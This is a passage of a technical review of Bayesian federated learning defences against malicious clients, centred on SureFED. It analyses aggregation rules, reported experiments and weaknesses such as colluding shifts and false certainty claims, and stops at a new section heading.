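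A Gaussian also has only one peak. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, changes a network's parameters but not its predictions, so the exact posterior has a peak for every such arrangement. Clients that start from the same parameters, as in federated averaging, are more likely to end up near the same peak.

### Averaging weighted by precision

*Peer-to-peer Federated Learning on Graphs* (2019) treats federated learning as a form of social learning, in which each client holds a belief about the model, updates it on its own data and merges it with its neighbours' beliefs. Its experiments used variational inference and only two clients, which together trained a network with little or no loss of accuracy compared with training on their pooled data. *Peer-to-Peer Variational Federated Learning Over Arbitrary Graphs* (Wang, Lalitha and colleagues, 2022) developed the approach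 into BayP2PFL, which SureFED builds on.

In BayP2PFL, client $i$ combines the Gaussian posteriors of its neighbours and itself, one parameter at a time:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2} \leftarrow \sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{T_{ij}}{\sigma_j^2}, \qquad \mu_i \leftarrow \sigma_i^2 \sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{T_{ij}}{\sigma_j^2}\, \mu_j .$$

The $\sigma_i^2$ in the second formula is the new variance from the first. BayP2PFL fixes the trust weights $T_{ij}$ in advance.

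Suppose two clients with equal trust weights estimate a parameter as 1.0 with variance 0.01 and 3.0 with variance 0.09. Their precisions are 100 and 11.1, so the combined mean is

$$\frac{100 \times 1.0 + 11.1 \times 3.0}{100 + 11.1} = 1.2 ,$$

whereas a plain average would give 2.0. The combined variance is 0.018, higher than the first client's own 0.01. If the two estimates rested on separate evidence, Bayes' rule would add the full precisions and give 0.009. But in a network, neighbours' models already contain some of one another's evidence, and adding full precisions would count it again in every round. With weights that add up to one, two identical posteriors combine into the same posterior.

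Precision weighting preserves rare knowledge that other rules lose. Suppose nine ordinary hospitals report the prior for $b$, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a specialist reports an estimate of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The specialist's precision is 25, and each of the other hospitals has a precision of 0.44. The combined value is 1.72, compared with 0.2 for a plain average and 0 for the median. This method doesn't require deciding whether the specialist is an outlier, because the other hospitals reported that they knew almost nothing about $b$.

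In experiments with neural networks, the gain from this weighting is hard to detect. Jamoussi, Serra and colleagues (2024) show in *Information-Geometric Barycenters for Bayesian Federated Learning* that the formulas give the Gaussian with the smallest average KL divergence to the clients' posteriors. They also compared five ways of combining posteriors across ten honest clients with different label proportions. On CIFAR-10, with three Bayesian layers, precision weighting reached 64.6% accuracy, averaging the means and variances separately reached 64.5%, and results varied by two to three points between runs. No rule was clearly best in a statistical test of the quality of the predicted probabilities. Precision weighting is nearly the same as plain averaging when clients' precisions for a parameter are similar, so the large gain in the hospital example depends on very unequal precisions.

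In Jamoussi and colleagues' tests with two Bayesian layers, all five Bayesian methods scored slightly below ordinary federated averaging on Fashion-MNIST and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. These results contradict their statement that every Bayesian method consistently beat federated averaging, which reached 61.6% on CIFAR-10.

The formulas don't check whether a client's mean and variance are true. An attacker that reports the same variance as everyone else has as much influence as under plain averaging, and one that reports a tiny variance has far more. Zhang, Yuan and Zhu (2025), in *Byzantine-resilient federated online learning for Gaussian process regression*, address this problem for a Bayesian method that predicts a function's values directly. Clients send a predicted mean and variance for each test input, and the server trims the highest and lowest means and variances.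 They assume fewer than a quarter of the clients are Byzantine. Trimming the lowest variances stops false claims of certainty, but it would also discard the specialist's predictions for patients with the rare symptom, since those would have the lowest variance.

A defence has to use Bayesian inference for more than averaging. In its bounded-confidence test, SureFED uses a client's uncertainty about its own parameters to set how much disagreement the client tolerates. Other defences infer whether each client is honest, or change the loss so that bad data have less effect on the posterior.

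### Estimating which clients are honest

*Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) models the server's uncertainty about which clients are honest. The clients train ordinary networks. The server estimates the probability $h_i$ that client $i$ is honest in the current round, jointly with the average update.

The server starts with the plain average of the updates $x_i$ and their average squared distance from it, $\sigma^2$. It then repeats two steps. First it updates the probabilities:

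$$h_i \leftarrow \left(1 + \frac{1-\bar{h}}{\bar{h}} \cdot \frac{1}{p(x_i)}\right)^{-1}, \qquad p(x_i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average of the current probabilities. Then it recomputes $\hat{x}$ and $\sigma^2$ as averages weighted by $h_i$. Updates far from $\hat{x}$ lose weight, which moves $\hat{x}$ away from them and shrinks $\sigma^2$, so they lose more weight in the next pass. The estimated share of attackers is $1 - \bar{h}$, so the operator doesn't have to supply $f$.

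The published algorithm starts every $h_i$ at 1, which makes the factor $(1-\bar{h})/\bar{h}$ zero. The probabilities would then never change, and the algorithm would return the plain average. The code used in the experiments must differ here, because its results are much better than the plain average's.

Karakulev and colleagues derive the method from the simpler problem of selecting the $n-f$ updates with the smallest spread around their own average. They prove that an exact solution meets the definition of robustness in *Fixing by Mixing*, with a coefficient of $4(1+r)$. With 50 clients, the coefficient is 4.5 for 5 attackers and 12 for 20, compared with 6.75 and 18 for Krum. They assume that attackers are a minority, and their proof doesn't cover the Bayesian approximation that the server runs.

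The experiments tested the method with 20 clients on Dirichlet splits. The table shows results for $\beta = 0.5$ with eight malicious clients, which either reversed their gradients and multiplied them by four or planted a backdoor.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 accuracy, reversed gradients (%) | Fashion-MNIST backdoor accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 backdoor accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10 | 98 | 100 |
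| Median | 64 | 97 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 64 | 97 | 100 |
| Geometric median | 78 | 95 | 96 |
| Multi-Krum | 88 | 1 | 8 |
| Bayesian Robust Aggregation | 88 | 1 | 8 |

The method did as well as Multi-Krum, which Karakulev and colleagues had set to keep exactly 12 updates, without needing that information, which is useful in practice. It also remained robust when up to nine of the 20 clients attacked in some rounds and behaved honestly in others, with 89% accuracy and 8% backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10. Without attackers, it matched plain averaging.

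None of these attacks used a small shift agreed among colluding attackers, but the selection problem suggests that such an attack would succeed. Suppose that 20 attackers in the earlier example with 50 clients all send −0.84. The 30 values with the smallest spread then come from the 20 attackers and the ten honest clients nearest to them. Those 30 values average −0.81, while the plain average of all 50 is −0.34. Identical updates have no spread, so a rule that selects a tight group will tend to choose the colluders.

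The method has similar trouble with unusual honest clients. In the original example with ten hospitals, the eight updates with the smallest spread are the same eight that the simple distance filter kept, including both attackers but not the specialist. A separate variance for each parameter might have helped, but Karakulev and colleagues explain that their approach can't use one in large networks, because the term that measures distances would grow with the number of parameters while the term for the clients' honesty would not. They therefore use a single variance for the whole update, which doesn't distinguish well-known parameters from poorly known ones.

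### Losses that limit the effect of bad data

Mildner, Hamelijnck and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Generalised Variational Inference*, address a different problem, which is that Bayes' rule itself can go wrong when the model's assumptions are false. They represent bad data by Huber contamination, in which a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples, less than half, comes from an arbitrary other distribution:

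$$P_0 = (1-\varepsilon) P_w + \varepsilon G .$$

Here $P_w$ is the distribution the model describes and $G$ is the source of the outliers. With the usual likelihood, a single example can have an unlimited effect, because $-\log p$ has no upper limit as the probability $p$ of its label approaches zero. Their method, FedGVI, lets clients use a bounded loss instead. For classification they use

$$L = \frac{1 - p^{\delta}}{\delta}, \qquad 0 < \delta \le 1 ,$$

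which never exceeds $1/\delta$. Suppose a network gives the recorded label of a flipped example a probability of 0.001. With $\delta = 0.5$, the loss is 1.9 instead of 6.9. The gradient with respect to the network's score for that label shrinks by a factor of $p^{\delta}$, to about 3% of its usual size. However, an honest client's first few patients with a rare symptom can look just as improbable to the network, and the loss reduces their influence too.

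FedGVI also lets the operator replace the KL term in the free energy with another divergence, so that training relies less on a poor prior. Mildner and colleagues point out that users rarely have a prior they believe in, and that the usual choice for neural networks, a normal distribution centered at zero, is mostly a convention.

The server starts each round by sending out its current posterior. Each client divides out its own earlier contribution, so that its data don't count twice, and uses the result, called the cavity distribution, as its prior. The client then minimises the robust loss plus the divergence from this prior, and returns the logarithm of the change, scaled by a damping factor. The server adds up these changes and computes a new posterior.

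Mildner and colleagues prove that the method is robust to a misspecified likelihood, and they report better robustness and predictions on synthetic data and real datasets including MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They also prove that if the algorithm converges, it reaches a minimum of the combined objective, at least when the server and clients use KL divergences, but this result does not establish that it converges.

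These guarantees apply to clients that follow the protocol but have bad data. A Byzantine client can ignore the robust loss and send any update. If the server uses the KL divergence and the damping factors sum to one, its new posterior is the weighted geometric mean of the clients' posteriors. For Gaussians, this is again precision-weighted averaging, which does not protect against false updates.

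A bounded loss could still be useful in a defence like SureFED. If 5% of a hospital's records have wrong labels, it could keep those records from distorting the model the hospital uses to judge its neighbours. But it would not help a client whose labels are mostly false, because the theory requires the share of contaminated data to stay below half.

### Testing whether a neighbour has trained

*A Secure and Private Distributed Bayesian Federated Learning Design* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the free energy to detect Byzantine neighbours in a wireless network without a server. Honest training should fit the data while keeping the client's posterior fairly close to the prior, whereas a random model will probably be very far from the prior.

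In this design, a device estimates its neighbour's prior, which it doesn't have access to, from the posteriors they have both received. Each device's prior combines the posteriors it received in the previous round, and two neighbours usually received some of the same ones. The device averages the logarithms of those shared posteriors to approximate its neighbour's prior. It then computes the KL divergence from that estimate to the neighbour's new posterior, and treats the neighbour as Byzantine if the result exceeds a threshold. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses which neighbours to exchange models with, and another step gives suspicious neighbours less weight.

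Yang and colleagues simulated six devices, one of them Byzantine, on MNIST with unevenly distributed labels. They report that their method's accuracy was up to 30% higher than that of random connections with plain averaging. Its accuracy was similar to that of a scheme in which devices prove cryptographically that they trained properly, but generating a proof takes 7 seconds, compared with 30 milliseconds for their method. With 12 devices, accuracy fell for every method as the number of attackers rose, and it collapsed for random connections with plain averaging once half the devices were Byzantine.

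These results provide little evidence about capable attackers, because Yang and colleagues assume that Byzantine devices send random models without training. Colluding attackers could instead skip training and return the average model they received, plus a small shift they had agreed on. Such a model could be closer to the estimated prior than an honest one, which has moved to fit new data. Yang and colleagues also did not compare their test with the median, Krum or another robust aggregation rule.

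The design's aims of protecting privacy and detecting attackers also conflict. A curious neighbour could use an accurate estimate of a device's prior to reconstruct the device's private data, so the design requires the estimate to be wrong by at least a set amount whenever a neighbour receives two successive models from the same device. This error also makes attackers harder to recognise.

### How reliable the stated uncertainty is

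A tolerance based on posterior standard deviations is reliable only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its uncertainty estimates match how often, or by how much, it is wrong. If the hospital reported a standard deviation of 0.2 for $a$ instead of 0.05, the attacker's value of 1.6 would be only two standard deviations from the hospital's 2.0 and would pass. If the hospital reported too small a standard deviation, it would reject honest neighbours.

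Jamoussi and colleagues tested calibration in federated learning by making the last one, two or three layers of a five-layer network Bayesian and measuring the gap between the confidence of its predictions and their accuracy. When there is no gap, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The gap shrank as they added Bayesian layers, but rounds took longer. They also measured the average negative log-probability of the correct labels, which is lower for better predictions. With three Bayesian layers and precision weighting, it was 0.52 on SVHN and 1.00 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.66 and 1.25 for pFedBayes, an earlier Bayesian method. On Fashion-MNIST, their method did worse than pFedBayes, at 0.46 against 0.34.

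These measurements concern predictions, while SureFED's tolerance depends on the standard deviation of each parameter, which can be far off even when predictions are nearly right. In the example with two correlated parameters, predictions depend only on the sum. The diagonal Gaussian gives the sum a standard deviation of 0.14 instead of the exact 0.10, so its predictions would be slightly too cautious. But its standard deviation for each parameter is seven times too small. Better calibrated predictions are therefore weak evidence that a parameter-by-parameter test has the right tolerance.

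It is difficult to check a neural network's parameter uncertainty directly, because many different parameter settings make the same predictions, so no parameter has a single true value. In linear regression with a known true model, an experimenter can count how often the true value lies within two posterior standard deviations of the posterior mean.

Mildner and colleagues warn that standard Bayesian methods can also become overconfident, with too narrow a posterior, when the model is misspecified. Treating repeated data as new is one way this can happen. SureFED's free energy uses each round's posterior as the next round's prior, which is correct if every batch contains new examples. If the hospital processed its 3,600 records four times this way, the precision of $a$ would rise to about 1,600 and its standard deviation would fall from 0.05 to 0.025. An honest neighbour's value of 2.1 would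 then be four standard deviations away instead of two.

Heydaribeni and colleagues allowed up to 8,000 training epochs, and their MNIST clients averaged only 101 images each. If their code follows the formula literally, it counts each image many times and the stated uncertainty becomes much too small. Keeping the original prior throughout training would avoid this, because repeated passes would then only improve the fit of $q$ to a single posterior.

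## What the experiments show and leave untested

In SureFED, each client trains two Bayesian networks. It trains the local model on its own data alone, while it shares the social model with its neighbours and combines it with theirs. In the bounded-confidence test, a client accepts a neighbour's social model only if every parameter lies within $\kappa$ posterior standard deviations of the client's own local model. It then averages the models it has accepted, weighted by precision as in BayP2PFL. Heydaribeni and colleagues tested SureFED with $\kappa = 2$ on image classifiers in a network of 50 clients, 20 of them compromised. SureFED did at least as well as every competing method under every attack tested. The reason is less clear because the experiments don't separate the use of uncertainty from SureFED's other features. They also didn't include attackers who tried to get past the two-standard-deviation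 test.

### Accuracy under five attacks

Clients had an average of 101 training images each for MNIST, 197 for FEMNIST and 2,560 for CIFAR-10. For the first two datasets, they trained a small network with two convolutional and two linear layers. For CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-20, a deeper standard network. Training ran for up to 8,000 rounds. In each round, a client trained on five batches of five images and then exchanged models with its neighbours.

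Five of the six attacks are meant to lower accuracy: label flipping, *A Little Is Enough*, and three in which compromised clients flip bits in their stored parameters, multiply randomly chosen parameters by a large number, or add Gaussian noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each of these attacks on FEMNIST, then each method's lowest accuracy across the five attacks on the other two datasets. BayP2PFL, the Bayesian method that SureFED builds on, has no defence.

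| Method | Label flipping | *A Little Is Enough* | Bit flipping | Random scaling | Gaussian noise | Lowest, MNIST | Lowest, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SureFED | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 | 96 | 71 |
| BayP2PFL | 63 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Zeno | 51 | 2 | 29 | 2 | 51 | 10 | 10 |
| Trimmed mean | 51 | 16 | 70 | 73 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Clipping | 67 | 22 | 53 | 34 | 57 | 80 | 14 |
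| FLTrust | 61 | 59 | 54 | 68 | 57 | 10 | 62 |

Without attackers, SureFED reached 96% accuracy on MNIST, 73% on FEMNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy stayed the same under all five attacks. Every other method fell to 14% or lower at least once. Random guessing would achieve about 2% on FEMNIST, which has 62 classes.

SureFED's advantage is largest on FEMNIST, where each client holds one writer's characters. It beat the next best method by 14 points under the *A Little Is Enough* attack and by 16 under Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, at least one other method came within three points of SureFED under every attack, but which method did so varied. The CIFAR-10 data was split IID, so those results don't test tolerance of non-IID data. SureFED's consistency is still valuable because a defender can't pick a method after seeing the attack.

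*A Little Is Enough* was also surprisingly weak on CIFAR-10. BayP2PFL kept 67% accuracy with no defence, and the trimmed mean kept 61%. In the original experiments by Baruch and colleagues, the attack cut accuracy under the trimmed mean by 45% with half the share of attackers. The IID split can't fully explain the difference, since Baruch and colleagues also divided one dataset among their clients. Perhaps the attack was less well tuned here.

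### A backdoor that partly survives

The sixth attack plants a backdoor and follows the settings of the distributed backdoor attack. On MNIST, SureFED's backdoor accuracy was 24%, compared with 100% for every other method. On FEMNIST, it was 23%, while the other methods ranged from 64% to 82%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 96% on MNIST and 73% on FEMNIST for all methods except the trimmed mean, which fell to 60% on FEMNIST. Heydaribeni and colleagues report no backdoor results for CIFAR-10.

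This is a large improvement, but nearly a quarter of the images with the trigger still received the attackers' label. It isn't certain how much of this the attack caused, because there is no figure for a model trained without attackers. If the trigger had no effect on such a model, the model would give the attackers' label to about a tenth of MNIST images and probably only a few per cent of FEMNIST images. The 23% on FEMNIST therefore suggests that some of the malicious training reached the honest clients.

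### Whom did the clients accept?

If SureFED rejects all 20 attackers, the honest clients learn from 30 clients' data, compared with up to 50 in the run without attackers. Yet accuracy was the same in both cases to the nearest percentage point on all three datasets, so the other 20 clients' honest data apparently added nothing measurable. Thirty clients may already have had enough data between them, or honest clients may have rejected many of one another even without attackers, so that losing 20 neighbours made little difference.

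The paper reports neither acceptance rates, which would help to decide between these explanations, nor the accuracy of clients that train alone. Training alone is the natural baseline, because a client that rejected every neighbour would be immune to every attack and would show the same flat results as SureFED. Complete isolation is unlikely here. Heydaribeni and colleagues say that local models are inaccurate because clients have little data, and in the BALANCE experiments training alone nearly tripled the worst-off client's error. The partial backdoor also suggests some exchange with malicious neighbours. This evidence does not show how much honest clients still collaborated during the test.

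SureFED's success against *A Little Is Enough* is hard to explain by its test alone. With 20 attackers among 50 clients, each malicious parameter needs to be only about 0.84 honest standard deviations from the honest mean. If the FEMNIST network's roughly 104,000 parameters vary independently and normally, an honest model will be more than four standard deviations from the mean in at least one of them. The test rejects a model if even one parameter is outside the permitted range, so a client whose local model is near the honest mean should reject its honest neighbours before it rejects these attackers.

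Another part of SureFED may account for much of its robustness. Early in training, a client also checks its own social model and resets any parameter outside the permitted range to the local model's value. This would limit how far small malicious shifts can accumulate, even if the client accepts the models that carry them. A run without the reset would show how much it contributes.

Another useful experiment would keep the separate local model but replace the posterior standard deviations with one fixed tolerance for all parameters. If accuracy stayed the same, the benefit would come from the clean reference, and Bayesian uncertainty would be unnecessary. BALANCE doesn't provide this test, because it uses a single tolerance but compares neighbours with a model that has already absorbed their updates.

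The choice of $\kappa$ is untested too. Heydaribeni and colleagues report results only for $\kappa = 2$, although they say $\kappa$ is easy to tune. They also prove, for linear regression, that honest clients accept one another, but with a value of about 4. A larger value admits more honest neighbours but also more attackers. A sweep would show whether there is a wide range of values between those that reject nearly everyone and those that accept nearly everyone.

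These gaps are in the version revised in March 2024. The abstract by Heydaribeni and colleagues on the ICLR 2026 site has the same wording and describes no new experiments, though the paper may include some.

### How fair the comparison was

The paper reports accuracy "without attackers" only for SureFED, which matters because the methods were trained differently. The Bayesian networks used Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, with a learning rate of 0.001. The ordinary networks used stochastic gradient descent, with a rate of 0.01 and momentum for clipping and the trimmed mean, and a rate of 0.1 for Zeno. Heydaribeni and colleagues explain that ordinary networks converged better and were more accurate this way.

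The backdoor runs suggest that the optimisers don't explain the large gaps. That attack barely lowers clean accuracy, and under it the ordinary networks matched SureFED's 96% on MNIST. They also matched its 73% on FEMNIST, except with the trimmed mean. The choice of optimiser could still affect how much damage a particular attack does. The comparison with BayP2PFL avoids this problem because both methods train Bayesian networks in the same way. Under *A Little Is Enough*, SureFED's additions raised accuracy from 78% to 96% on MNIST, from 4% to 73% on FEMNIST and from 67% to 71% on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that the additions work in combination.

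Some of the competing methods did worse than they should have. The trimmed mean fell to chance level under Gaussian noise on all three datasets, its lowest result on each, even though it was given the number of attackers. If 20 attackers add large symmetric noise, about ten of their values for a given parameter fall at each extreme. Dropping the 20 lowest and 20 highest values removes them all and leaves ten values from honest clients. This attack should be among the easiest for a trimmed mean to withstand, so an error in the implementation or settings is a plausible cause.

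FLTrust's 10% accuracy on MNIST under label flipping is also odd. Its accuracy under the same attack was 61% and 62% on the two harder datasets, and Cao and colleagues reported an error of 4% on an IID version of MNIST. Heydaribeni and colleagues don't say how much trusted data FLTrust had, or how they adapted it to a network without a server, which it was designed to use.

The reported 50 clients with 2,560 training images each would need 128,000 images, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. The reported 400 test images per client would total 20,000, twice the number available. Either clients shared images, fewer than 50 took part, or the figures are wrong. Shared images would make honest clients' models more alike, which would make any screening for attackers easier.

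The results also include no repeated runs or margins of error. The 50 clients together had about 600 test images on MNIST (an average of 12 each) and 1,100 on FEMNIST (22 each). Sampling alone gives the accuracies a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points on MNIST and 1.3 on FEMNIST. The large gaps are well beyond this error, but differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

### Three variations on label flipping

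Heydaribeni and colleagues also varied the share of compromised clients on MNIST. SureFED remained accurate at every share they tried, which is consistent with their claim that it doesn't need an honest majority.

On FEMNIST, accuracy was 73% in the complete network. It was the same when a random 20% of the connections between clients were removed, and in another run where the missing connections were redrawn every 100 rounds. Accuracy was also 73% whether the compromised clients were those with the most accurate local models, those with the least accurate ones, or a random selection.

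All three studies used label flipping, one of the mildest attacks in the main experiments. With 40% of clients compromised, it lowered undefended BayP2PFL's accuracy by only seven points on MNIST and ten on FEMNIST. The claim about majorities therefore remains untested against colluding attackers, who benefit most from being numerous.

The network study was also a mild test. In the complete network, each honest client has 49 neighbours, 20 of them malicious. Removing a fifth of the connections leaves it with about 39, about 16 of them malicious, so the proportion hardly changes. A sparse network in which some clients have mostly malicious neighbours would be a harder test. Every run used the full SureFED algorithm, so these studies don't show what any individual part of it contributes.

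### How other defences are tested

Most of these shortcomings are common in the field. Raj P V and colleagues complain that methods are hard to assess because papers use such different datasets, splits, attacks and metrics. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers from leading venues and identified six choices that can make a defence look stronger than it is. They then re-tested three defences to see how much these choices matter.

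The table shows the share of papers that made each choice, with an example from the re-tests. The example in the fourth row uses plain averaging, and the others use the trimmed mean. Unless noted otherwise, 20% of clients were malicious and used Fang and colleagues' attack on a known aggregation rule.

| Choice | Share of papers | What the re-tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on MNIST | 30% | Accuracy fell by two points or less on MNIST, but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
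| IID data | About 50% | Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 80% with a moderately uneven split ($\beta = 0.5$) and 59% with a very uneven one ($\beta = 0.1$) |
| One gradient step per round | About 40% | An earlier study lost 15 points on MNIST over 2,000 rounds; federated averaging lost two over 50 rounds |
| No test on a very large network | 76% | With over 300,000 clients, plain averaging was unaffected when fewer than 2% were malicious |
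| Simple attacks | About 40% | A stronger attack cut the 59% on Fashion-MNIST to 51% |
| No results for individual clients | 96% | Overall accuracy on FEMNIST was 66% under attack, but most clients were below that |

Making clients' data more unequal by lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced SureFED's accuracy by only two points without an attack, from 88% to 86%, but by 21 points under attack. Khan and colleagues also tried a split that sorts clients into groups with nearly identical data inside each group, and under the same attack accuracy never fell below 75%. Describing both splits only as "non-IID" would hide this difference.

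By these standards, SureFED's evaluation is better than many. It includes FEMNIST, which only a fifth of the surveyed papers used, and divides the data naturally by writer. However, it does not test very unequal label proportions. Khan and colleagues list three of the six attacks (label flipping, bit flipping and Gaussian noise) as simple and *A Little Is Enough* as strong, but the evaluation does not include Fang and colleagues' attack or Min-Max.

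SureFED's results also consist of one accuracy per experiment, with nothing on individual clients or classes. A single figure can conceal greater harm to less common classes, as Khan and colleagues found when they gave one CIFAR-10 class ten times as many training images as each of the others. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, but the average of the ten classes' accuracies was 27%, because the attack did less harm to the common class. In the hospital example, overall accuracy could likewise stay high after the network lost the specialist's knowledge of the rare symptom.

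A re-test of FedRecover shows why comparison with the simplest baseline matters. FedRecover repairs a poisoned model by using stored records of earlier updates to estimate what honest clients would have sent, and it asks clients for real updates only occasionally. In one test, it brought accuracy back to about 76%, while training a new model from scratch with the same number of real updates reached about 80%. For SureFED, the corresponding baseline would be clients that train alone.

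### What a tailored attack would involve

Khan and colleagues recommend testing every defence against strong published attacks and against an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence. They demonstrated the difference between the two kinds of attack with FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its history and removes clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction.

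In the adaptive attack on FLDetector, malicious clients compute the same prediction as the detector and add a harmful change to it. They set the length of the change to the average distance between clients' predicted and actual updates, so a malicious update differs from its prediction about as much as an honest one does. Under Fang and colleagues' attack, FLDetector had made no mistakes on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, even with slightly altered data. Under the adaptive attack, with federated averaging and 20% malicious clients, it missed every attacker on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 it missed two-thirds of the attackers and removed 17% of the honest clients. It also missed every attacker on FEMNIST, as it had under Fang and colleagues' attack.

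An adaptive attack on SureFED would replace FLDetector's prediction with the honest client's local model. Byzantine clients can send a different model to each neighbour, so for each honest client $i$ the attackers would look for the model $v$ that solves

$$\max_v \; L(w^i(v)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |v_k - \mu_{i,k}| \le \kappa\, \sigma_{i,k} \;\text{ for every parameter } k .$$

Here $w^i(v)$ is client $i$'s social model after it has averaged in $v$, $L$ is the loss on clean data, and $\mu_{i,k}$ and $\sigma_{i,k}$ are the mean and standard deviation of parameter $k$ in the client's local model. For a backdoor, the attackers would instead maximise the share of images with the trigger that receive the label they chose.

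Honest clients never share their local models, so real attackers would have to estimate $\mu_{i,k}$ and $\sigma_{i,k}$ by training on the data of the clients they control. An evaluation should therefore include attackers who know the exact values, as a worst case, and attackers who have only estimates. SureFED also weights accepted models by their stated precision, which its test doesn't check, so the attackers should be free to choose that precision. The attack should run throughout training, because small accepted shifts can add up, and attackers should be allowed to wait for the rounds in which the test is most lenient.

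Such an experiment should report how many honest and malicious models the clients accept in each round, and the accuracy of the worst-off client. Repeating it for several values of $\kappa$ would show what honest clients lose when attackers are kept out. A client can always ignore its neighbours and train alone, so SureFED would be worth using under attack only if its clients still did better than that.

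Nobody seems to have published an independent test of SureFED, though a comparison inside a paper on another defence would be easy to miss.

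## Where uncertainty-based screening can fail

A few calculations from SureFED's algorithm reveal weak points that its experiments didn't cover. Some appear even without an attacker, because honest clients can also fail the screening.

### One failed parameter rejects the whole model

SureFED's bounded-confidence test rejects a peer if any mean in its social model lies more than $\kappa$ posterior standard deviations from the client's local mean. Heydaribeni and colleagues' MNIST network has about 98,000 parameters, so an honest peer must pass that many comparisons at once. They don't calculate how often that would happen. This report's own estimate, below, rests on a simple model.

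Suppose the differences between the client's local means and an honest peer's means are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and the test's limit is $c$ times $s$ for every parameter. The peer then passes with probability

$$\left(2\Phi(c) - 1\right)^{98{,}000} .$$

This reaches one half only when $c$ is about 4.5. Suppose honest models scatter equally around a common mean, and colluding attackers all send this mean plus 0.84 standard deviations of the scatter, the shift that captured the median of 50 clients.

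| Limit $c$ | Parameters on which an honest peer exceeds it | Honest peer passes | Attacker passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 4,500 | never | never |
| 3 | about 265 | never | never |
| 4 | 6.2 | 0.2% | 93% |
| 4.5 | 0.7 | 51% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 95% | nearly always |

The attackers pass more easily because their models have no scatter of their own, and the largest of 98,000 differences depends much more on scatter than on a small constant shift. If the limit is set so that honest peers pass half the time, attackers could raise their shift to 2.0 standard deviations and still pass half the time. In this model, no value of $\kappa$ both admits most honest peers and excludes the attackers.

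Yet SureFED with $\kappa = 2$ kept 96% accuracy on MNIST under the *A Little Is Enough* attack. Either the model is wrong somewhere or something other than the test protected the clients.

The most doubtful assumption is that parameters vary independently, since a network's parameters are correlated. But even if only 100 of them varied independently, the limit would have to be 2.7 standard deviations for honest peers to pass half the time, and attackers would then pass 87% of the time. Correlation makes the test easier for both honest peers and attackers, but attackers still pass more often.

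The posterior standard deviations may also be much larger than the disagreements. With $\kappa = 2$, they would have to be about 2.25 times as large for an honest peer to pass half the time. This is plausible, because all clients start from the same means and training on a hundred images can't move most parameters far. But standard deviations that large would let the attackers pass as well.

Repeated mixing could explain why the attackers did little harm. It brings the honest clients' social models close together, and because the attackers scale their shift to the spread of those models, the shift shrinks too. The experimental attack may also have used a different shift from the one assumed here, and a much larger shift could have failed the test.

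One measurement would settle most of this. For each peer and each round, an experimenter could record the largest ratio of disagreement to posterior standard deviation,

$$\max_k \frac{|\mu_{i,k} - \mu_{j,k}|}{\sigma_{i,k}} ,$$

where $\mu_{i,k}$ and $\sigma_{i,k}$ belong to client $i$'s local model and $\mu_{j,k}$ to peer $j$'s social model. A peer passes exactly when this number is at most $\kappa$. If attackers' ratios are usually above 2 and honest peers' below, the test works. If both are below 2, the clients accepted the attackers and survived for another reason. If both are above, the clients were training alone.

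The most direct remedy is to screen each parameter separately, using a peer's values that fall inside the range and ignoring the rest. At $c = 2$, an honest peer would then lose about 5% of its values instead of all of them. However, a single bad value would then no longer expose an attacker who tampers with parameters at random. Separate screening also would not stop a small shared shift.

### False claims of certainty

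SureFED checks a peer's means but not its variances, although the variances determine how much weight the peer gets. Suppose a client accepts three models with equal trust. Two have a variance of 1 for some parameter, and the third comes from an attacker who claims a variance of 0.01. The precisions (inverse variances) are 1, 1 and 100, so the attacker gets 98% of the weight for that parameter.

The false certainty also spreads to other clients. The combined precision is the average of the three, which is 34, so the client's social model now has a standard deviation of 0.17. A neighbour that accepts this model alongside two with a variance of 1 will give it 94% of the weight. The client also learns more slowly from its own data, because new examples with a total precision of 1 now move its estimate only 3% of the way towards the value they indicate, compared with halfway for an estimate with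 a variance of 1.

The damage to the mean is limited, however. Every accepted mean lies within $\kappa$ local standard deviations of the client's local mean, so their weighted average does too, whatever precision the attacker claims. Early in training, SureFED applies the same limit to the client's own social model, overwriting any mean outside it with the local model's value. With diagonal Gaussians, an average of accepted models is already within this limit, so overwriting can act only when the client has accepted no model. The limit on accepted models therefore contains the attack more than overwriting does. In Heydaribeni and colleagues' algorithm listing, overwriting also replaces only the mean and leaves a false variance in place.

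The range gives less protection where the client is less certain. The ordinary hospital's local model had $a = 2.0$ with a standard deviation of 0.05 and $b = 0$ with a standard deviation of 1.5. With $\kappa = 2$, an attacker can move $a$ by at most 0.1 but can put $b$ anywhere between −3 and 3. Suppose the attacker claims $b = -3$ with a precision of 100, while the honest specialist reports $b = 2$ with a precision of 25. Combining these with the hospital's own estimate of 0, which has a precision of 0.44, gives $b = -2.0$, so the hospital's model now responds to the rare symptom with the wrong sign.

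A cap on precision would help. If the hospital allowed no peer a precision above 25, roughly what 220 patients with the rare symptom would justify, the combined value would be −0.5. A much lower cap would also leave little influence to the specialist, whose high precision made the weighting useful. Setting the cap therefore requires an estimate of how much data an honest client could have.

### When the local model is wrong

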